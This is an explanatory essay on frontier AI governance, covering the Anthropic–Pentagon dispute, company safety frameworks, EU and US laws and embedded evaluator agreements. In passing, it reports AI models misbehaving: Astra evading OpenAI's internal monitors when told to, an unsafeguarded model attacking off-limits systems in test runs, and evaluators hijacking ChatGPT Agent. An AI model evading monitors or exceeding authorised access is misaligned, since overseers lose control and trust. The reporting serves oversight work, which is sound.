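A government that buys AI models has an interest in them that a regulator does not. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much this can matter.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop all restrictions on Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

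According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting on 24 February 2026 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security.

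Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

In August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The court did not accept that officials feared sabotage by Anthropic, noting that the Pentagon had continued to pursue a contract with the company immediately afterwards.

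The Pentagon had also applied the label under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that Anthropic, whatever its motive, had "manipulated" Claude within the meaning of the law by training it not to perform certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the ruling covers work for the Defense Department, not the whole federal government.

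The case is not over. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

The case shows that a government can treat a safety restriction as a defect in something it has bought. A buyer may also demand better testing, since an army has little use for an unreliable model, but its interest in safety will depend on its own needs. The case does not show that a supplier should decide how an army uses its equipment. Hegseth objected to giving a company a veto, and Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions.

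The American government handles testing and military buying in different departments, which should keep the two tasks apart. The separation gave little protection in this case because the president extended the Pentagon's dispute to every federal agency. The US centre that tests frontier models also has the competing task of defending the industry against foreign regulation.

Company boards routinely fail to meet this condition because they also have to keep the company in business. Anthropic's trust comes closer because its members have no financial stake in the company, but the directors they choose still have to find customers and investors.

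### Risks that a structure defines for itself

Brand points out that a social problem is a set of facts plus a judgement that something needs to be done about them. That judgement can vary depending on whether a lobby group, academics or most of the public makes it.

This is a problem for safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous and how dangerous they must become before the safeguards apply. Wang observes that Anthropic's framework relies mainly on the company's own thresholds, risk reports and executive decisions, with outside review in some cases. A developer with a safeguard for every risk on its list will appear to have dealt with every serious risk, even if it left one off the list.

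The Pentagon saw a risk in a supplier restricting the use of its model, while Anthropic thought the danger lay in removing the restrictions. Two American laws also define supply-chain risk differently. According to National Law Review, one requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the other covers manipulation by "any person". Anthropic's conduct therefore counted as a risk under one law but not the other.

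Michaels admits that functional comparison is always somewhat circular. Comparatists define the problem by looking at institutions, then use that definition to identify more institutions. He accepts this as a normal part of interpretation. The circularity is less acceptable when one of the institutions being compared has defined the problem, since that institution will tend to do well in the comparison.

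A researcher can reduce the bias by describing the harm from the victims' side before reading any framework or statute. For example, the description "Patients go without treatment because someone used an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers" favours neither a board nor an agency. The researcher can then check how much of that harm each framework or law covers.

### Reputation, insurance and mission

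A defender of corporate governance can reply that directors care about more than the damages a court might award. An accident could ruin a company's reputation, an insurer could demand better safeguards, and some companies have a mission that requires them to consider the public.

Reputation helps most where the law is weak. Customers may leave a developer after a scandal even if no victim can prove a case in court. But customers have to find out who was responsible, and owners cannot lose more than their company is worth. If a developer already expects a $500 billion accident to bankrupt it, the risk to its reputation gives it little extra reason to prevent one.

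Insurance could close more of the gap, but developers have little reason to buy enough. In the illustrative example, full cover for a $500 billion loss would cost $5 billion a year at a fair price. Nine-tenths of that premium would go towards losses the developer could not pay itself. Shavell shows that companies in this position may sensibly insure for less than the harm they could cause, or not at all.

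A government could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that this tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe what they do, and less careful when insurers cannot. In the example, if the insurer could verify the $1 billion safeguard, it would cut the premium from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, and the developer would buy the safeguard. If the insurer could not verify it, the premium would stay at $5 billion and the developer would have no financial reason to buy the safeguard. The insurer would also need to be able to pay $500 billion, or it would be judgment proof too.

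A mission works by making directors count harm to other people. In the example, the safeguard becomes worth buying once directors give a dollar of loss that the company couldn't pay for one-third of the weight they give a dollar of the company's own losses. This is a lot to ask of a company under commercial pressure, but it is not impossible.

Anthropic's conduct in the Pentagon dispute is some evidence that a mission can have this effect. The company said that dropping its last two restrictions would undermine the purpose its founders created it for, and it refused to drop them even after Hegseth threatened it with exclusion. It later gave the appeals court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its refusal may also have won it some customers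 and recruits, so its motives are hard to separate.

Other companies do not have to follow. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns. A mission can narrow the gap at one developer, but the public remains exposed to the others.

### The risks against the four conditions

The table below applies the conditions to company boards and public agencies. Multi-stakeholder bodies have no column because their results depend heavily on who belongs to them. Without the power to compel, they generally fail the second condition for every risk.

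No risk meets all four conditions for both boards and agencies, so comparing them on a risk as broad as cyber attacks would be too crude. They can be compared on narrower problems they share, such as finding out what a model can do and cutting off a dangerous user. The race between developers is the hardest case, because a single board cannot solve it and a single government can do so only if it has jurisdiction over all the important developers.

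| Risk | Does it bear the loss? | Can it solve the problem itself? | Is the harm within its reach? | What competes for its attention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack using a model | Board: up to what the company can pay, if victims can trace the attack. Agency: through voters | Board: partly, by blocking users of its own model. Agency: only with power over developers | Board: no. Agency: if developer and victims are both in its territory | Board: revenue. Agency: the state may want the same capability for its own operations |
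| Biological attack using a model | Board: a small part. Agency: only the losses at home | Board: partly, for its own model. Agency: partly, for models it can restrict | Neither, once a disease spreads | Board: sales to researchers. Agency: support for medical research |
| Loss of control over agents during a test | Board: damage to its own systems, and some of the rest. Agency: through voters | Board: yes, if it acts in time. Agency: only if it learns in time and can order a stop | Board: until the agents reach other companies. Agency: until they reach other countries | Board: speed of development. Agency: promotion of national industry |
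| Race between developers | Board: it bears the cost of slowing down, but little of the cost of racing. Agency: through voters | Board: no. Agency: only for developers it can compel | Board: no. Agency: not if rivals are abroad | Board: market share. Agency: the national lead in AI |
| Mass surveillance by a government using a model | Board: very little. Agency: its own citizens bear it | Board: it can refuse to sell, but may be unable to enforce limits after delivery. Agency: yes, if it can bind the rest of the government | Board: no. Agency: yes, for surveillance at home | Board: government contracts. Agency: the state is also the user |

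## Setting the limits of acceptable risk

A test result can trigger a decision only if somebody has settled in advance what result would be too dangerous. A usable limit must therefore specify which models it covers, what level of capability or harm is too high, and what the developer must do when a model reaches that level. Companies, legislatures and the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice have each defined some of these elements but not others.

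### Limits that companies set for themselves

Developers publish their limits in safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as an event that kills or badly injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. No test can measure that directly, so the framework tracks capabilities that could lead to it in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level makes an existing danger significantly worse and needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could create an unprecedented danger, so it needs safeguards during development.

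Most of the evidence comes from automated tests, and OpenAI sets their warning scores in advance. Slower checks, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, can follow. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group, makes the final decision and can act without the group's advice. The board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same steps, so the person who decides whether a model has exceeded a limit can also change that limit.

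Anthropic used to have a similar rule. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model that was far enough below the next capability threshold, or one that had passed the threshold once stricter safeguards were in place. A February 2026 rewrite changed this approach and dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, mostly covers a roadmap of safety goals and the company's risk reports, with rules for external review.

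Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example of such a goal. Anthropic wanted its own system for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) to do at least as well as all the outside hackers in its reward programme by January 2027. It reported success in October 2026, based on its own comparison. Anthropic had described its confidence of succeeding as "moderate", which is reasonable for a research goal but would be odd for a limit on what it may release.

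The policy still contains thresholds, including one for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a share prospectus of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on its overall progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

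On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In the same post he recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic may lengthen its own. The decision to wait had some outside support from METR, which found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

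### How Astra came to be "Critical"

OpenAI has applied its Critical level for cybersecurity in a real decision. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (those the software's maker does not yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI published this wording in April 2025, sixteen months before it had a model that might qualify.

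On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Without waiting for a firm finding, OpenAI moved Astra's tests into more isolated environments, restricted the model's network access and paused work that did not meet the new controls. If it had waited, it would have run a possibly Critical model under weaker controls for another three and a half weeks.

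That finding came on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence:

- Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks.
- Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
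- In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also turned an ordinary user account on a well-protected operating system into one with full control.

The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but these results involve only one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to extrapolate. It chose the more cautious interpretation, at some commercial cost.

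If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version when it announced the designation. It had worked out the safeguards over the summer and described them in blog posts, while pausing only part of its work on Astra.

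The safeguards had to address both people misusing Astra and Astra taking harmful actions nobody had authorised. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that runs automatically whenever Astra uses tools. If the most serious kind of alert goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

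OpenAI also trained Astra to resist misuse. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, which simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack off-limits systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities.

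OpenAI concluded that all this would "sufficiently minimize" the risk and announced that conclusion in the same post as the designation. It released Astra two days later. The framework gives no figure for "sufficiently", so the decision rested on a difficult judgement. The release relied partly on monitoring, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes succeeded in evading the company's internal monitors when told to do so. OpenAI responded that, without such instructions, Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor. An outside body might well have accepted that response, but the framework did not require OpenAI to consult one.

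In practice, then, the Critical level put conditions on a release but did not prevent it. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a second case. On 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers a model built specifically to find and exploit security flaws. There is a good argument for the release, since OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, which the browser's maker has begun to fix.

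### Limits in law

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk very broadly, to include serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that a powerful general-purpose model could spread at scale. But it brings models under its rules using a much narrower measure, a threshold of 10^25 operations used in training. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

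The compute threshold determines which developers have duties, and Wang notes that these duties have applied since August 2025. The threshold does not set the level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back. The developer first assesses whether a model is that dangerous, and the Commission can overrule its assessment.

California's SB 53 is more specific about harm. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

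- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers above the law's compute threshold must publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue is more than $500 million. A state department must recommend updates to the definitions of covered models and developers every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

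New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The legislature then agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul on amendments that brought the act close to California's law, which has no such prohibition.

OpenAI's response to these laws shows that setting a figure for harm may change little. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written separately to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, uses California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. The financial figure in the Preparedness Framework is more than a hundred times higher. Yet the top cyber tier in the compliance framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical wording almost exactly, although a much lower limit on harm ought to produce a stricter limit on capability. No test can show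 that a model will cause more than 50 deaths, so someone has to judge which capability could lead to them, and the laws leave that judgement to the developer.

The two documents also differ in what they require. The compliance framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high, but only the Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development at the Critical level. California's SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow the compliance framework, which it published under that law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reports a similar complaint from Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI legislation. Calvin calls Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its main policy and objects that it has no binding provisions on using models inside the company. SB 53 can make a company's promises legally binding, but the company chooses which promises to include in its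 compliance framework.

### The drafting of the EU code

The EU's Code of Practice gave people outside the companies a chance to set more precise limits. Three working groups, chaired by the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, wrote its chapter on safety and security. The chairs and their deputies published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline. Campaign groups criticised developers' separate workshops with the chairs as privileged access.

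The first draft listed six risks: cyber attacks, weapons such as biological agents, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Under the final text, developers must always assess four of these. Automated AI research is no longer listed separately, and discrimination became a risk for developers to consider where relevant. Campaigners and several members of the European Parliament objected to that change.

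Under the code, developers define measurable tiers for each risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must then explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The drafters decided which risks developers have to consider but let each developer decide how much of each risk is acceptable, because the best evidence about capabilities was inside the companies and the tests were changing quickly. The drawback is that two signatories can put the same model in different tiers.

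In at least one case, the code led a company to cover a risk it had dropped, but not to set a limit for it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, arguing that many of the risks needed solutions across society. OpenAI's compliance framework covers "harmful manipulation" because it is one of the code's four risks, but the company calls its work on the subject "exploratory" and has not set any tiers for it.

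OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it.

### One cyber attack under four sets of rules

Suppose a criminal wants to shut down hospitals. He chooses the targets and supervises the attack, while an AI model finds unknown flaws in the hospitals' well-protected computers and writes the code to exploit them. The table shows how each set of rules would treat a model with this ability.

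| | Does the ability count if a criminal supervises the attack? | Does a model trained with little computing power count? | What must the developer do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, as Critical, if the model can do the technical work alone on many such systems | Yes | Have safeguards in place during development and before release |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, because the cyber clause requires a lack of meaningful human oversight | No | Publish a framework and follow it |
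| EU AI Act | Yes, as a threat to public safety | Only if the Commission adds the model | Assess and reduce the risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, as "cyber offence" | Only if the Act covers the model | Place the model in one of the developer's own tiers and justify the remaining risk |

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers an AI agent that attacks a hospital on its own, but it probably leaves out the more familiar danger of a criminal using the same model as a tool. In practice, OpenAI's compliance framework covers both because it also has to satisfy the EU code.

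The Preparedness Framework sets the only one of the four limits that an engineer could design a test for. It is also the only limit that a single company wrote and can remove.

### Who rewrites the limits, and how often

Critics object that a limit means little if the company can change it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's record gives this objection some support. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as voluntary. The company has revised the policy at least eight times since first publishing it in September 2023, and five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision can mean that a company is learning, but the February version also weakened the link between a dangerous capability and a duty to hold back, which is harder to explain that way.

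OpenAI's record is more mixed. The company kept the wording of its Critical cyber level unchanged from April 2025 until it applied the level to Astra, even though the designation delayed a product and drew attention to its dangers. The instruction to halt development proved less firm. On 18 August, between the first warning and the designation, OpenAI announced that it would revise the whole framework.

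OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, looks stricter in some respects than what came before. It describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. But it says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions, whereas the 2025 framework gave the group a role in every deployment that framework covered. This may only be loose wording in a blog post, but if the revised framework keeps it, the group's role will be weaker.

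Defenders of company frameworks reply that statutes go out of date even faster. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of reasoning models, which get much of their ability from extra training after the main training run. He argues that many compute thresholds, which predate this technique, would have missed models plainly at the frontier. Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models. He also proposes private certification as an alternative to a central regulator, so he has a reason to stress the weaknesses of legislation.

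The history of legislation partly supports his view. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no category for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add one during the negotiations. In the United States, President Biden set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order fifteen months later. New York amended its limit before it took effect.

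But these examples concern different problems. Technical change makes a compute threshold obsolete, while 50 deaths are just as serious however a developer trains its models. Political decisions, not progress in AI, removed Biden's order and New York's prohibition. And Ball's advice to look at the company is already partly in SB 53, which uses revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties.

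Company frameworks go out of date too. When OpenAI first had a model that might be Critical, its framework was sixteen months old and still had no standard for safeguards at that level. A company can fill such a gap in weeks, as OpenAI did, and a legislature is unlikely to act that fast. But a company can loosen a limit just as quickly, and how soon outsiders find out depends on which document it changes. OpenAI has to publish material changes to its compliance framework, with reasons, within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework, which contains the instruction to halt, sets no such deadline.

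## Getting and checking information about the models

A limit on dangerous capability has no effect unless someone who can enforce it learns that a model has reached it. The developer's researchers usually know first. During training they save and test copies of the model, called checkpoints. They write up the results, managers summarise the reports for directors, and some of this information goes on to agencies or outside evaluators. At each step, someone inside the company decides what to pass on.

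People outside the research team may be told about the results, allowed to examine the model themselves, or free to publish what they find, but having one kind of access does not guarantee the others. In June 2026 OpenAI let METR test a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and read the model's raw chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the evaluation.

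### What reaches the directors

Directors can legally ask to see almost anything in their company. Their difficulty is knowing what to ask for.

In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee. The committee can delay a release over safety concerns, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Managers brief it on the safety evaluations of major models, and it can ask them for more. Its chair at the time, Zico Kolter, was a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, so at least one member could question a test result on technical grounds. The other members came from business, law and national security.

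The committee still depends on managers to tell it what is happening. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI that has scrutinised its restructuring, lists some of the decisions employees made around the Hugging Face break-in: how to test an unreleased model of unknown capability, whether to supervise it, and how soon to resume training after a partial fix. Part-time directors on any board cannot follow decisions like these as staff make them.

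Employees can give directors a second source of information about the models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to let staff report dangers anonymously inside the company and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company does not have to show it to that director.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's whistleblowing channel went through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. An employee with a complaint about management might reasonably hesitate to use it.

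### What agencies can demand and what companies offer

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the technical documents a developer must keep and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of each request and set a deadline, and it can fine a developer for a false or incomplete answer. It sent its first binding requests in August 2026.

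Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself. The office may do so if the documents are not enough to determine whether a developer has complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its advisory panel of independent scientists. It can require access through an API (the interface programs use to send requests to a model) or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to carry out the tests.

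These are strong powers, but the office normally starts from the developer's own documents. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, for example, send it a safety report on each covered model around the time of release. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the office may struggle to reach a model that a developer uses only internally. Officials also have to protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little of what they find.

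Developers have voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute test models that the public could not use. In April 2026 the institute published results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result does not show how the model would perform against a well-protected company.

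AI companies can voluntarily give government evaluators extensive access. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) internal policy documents and models with some protections removed, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The two organisations met weekly, and the institute produced more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

The American centre had a similar arrangement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the centre's staff found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. They at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI corrected the flaws within one business day.

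Both accounts rest on OpenAI's own description, and a company has good reason to publicise cooperation that went well. Still, they suggest that a willing developer may show an agency more than it would get by formally requesting documents. But the British institute may not hear about incidents, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned, and because it needs a developer's consent for further tests, it has a reason to be tactful about its findings.

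### OpenAI's four agreements

Embedded evaluators are supposed to see more than an agency that tests a finished model. On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside frontier developers, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, with "employee-like access".

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it works. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors will get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers. Depending on the task, these can include checkpoints, source code,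 training data and conversations with the staff responsible.

The first assessments concern alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and the safeguards that should catch it if it does not. thezvi quotes the terms at length, and Mother Jones adds details on OpenAI's control over who takes part.

| Assessor | Task and length | Access to staff and records | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
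| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, plus training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A second, broader assessment of monitoring is not yet settled | Checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
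| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough. Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Researchers, models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved | Findings, after redactions, but nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs, finding faults and improving alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

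METR's first assessment is about reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by trial and error and rewarded for doing well. METR can choose what to investigate, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected.

Apollo has published the clearest rules on redaction. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

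If an employee tells Apollo that the team skipped a test, there may be no document to prove it. Under this rule, Apollo could then report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but readers might never learn what.

### The agreements against the pledge

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because staff can tell an evaluator what it has missed.

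Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had recently dismissed him and two colleagues who worked on safety, so he is not a neutral witness, but few people know more about how the company deals with evaluators. One of those colleagues, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week there. He had asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already made a public commitment.

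The tasks are also narrower than the evaluators wanted. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something "less expansive". thezvi observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

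It is true that nobody has settled a standard, and Anthropic had made the same point in September. But there was plenty of guidance. In May, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) had offered its own recommendations for outside testing, though not specifically for embedded evaluators. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). In shortened form, its five conditions are:

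1. Developers do not own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
2. Several organisations take part, with expertise in different risks, and can make their disagreements known.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. They can speak directly to the board and publish after a redaction process with a time limit and narrow grounds.
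4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The November agreements clearly do not meet the fifth condition. They come closer to meeting the second because four organisations are taking part, but all four are working on alignment and safeguards, and none has been assigned to study biological weapons. Restrictions on what Apollo and Transluce can publish are hard to reconcile with the third.

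thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well help OpenAI build safer models, but if its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, the public gets little independent checking from it.

Altman's promise also did not depend on a standard. OpenAI already knows what access its employees have, so it could have started from that and explained each exception.

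### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company's first partner for this work would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Faculty would evaluate Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic, under which it planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. This commercial relationship is hard to reconcile with the Forum's first condition.

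Talks with other evaluators were difficult. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. They worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for employees to watch the evaluators as they worked. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened.

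A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged material, and they generally cannot see the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions on narrow grounds, and METR can publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted material.

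This is a change from METR's earlier work, because a team with access to internal systems can search for things that nobody chose to show it. Three earlier reviews depended heavily on material that Anthropic had selected. METR (2025) relied on existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026 Anthropic showed METR the full version of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and METR (2026) publicly assessed the company's redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that the company's claims about automated research relied substantially on evidence outside the public report, only some of which METR had seen.

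Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes, a power it gave up over METR, although mistakes in SecureBio's field could kill many people. A careless report on biological risks could help an attacker, which is a reason for more caution, but narrow redactions could deal with that.

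Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks because outsiders cannot see the risks well enough. The company calls the comparison imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The biggest difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them.

Good access can also compromise auditors' independence. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than documents, because nobody can make sense of a million files without help. But he warns that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks may become too friendly with staff to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls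 this arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

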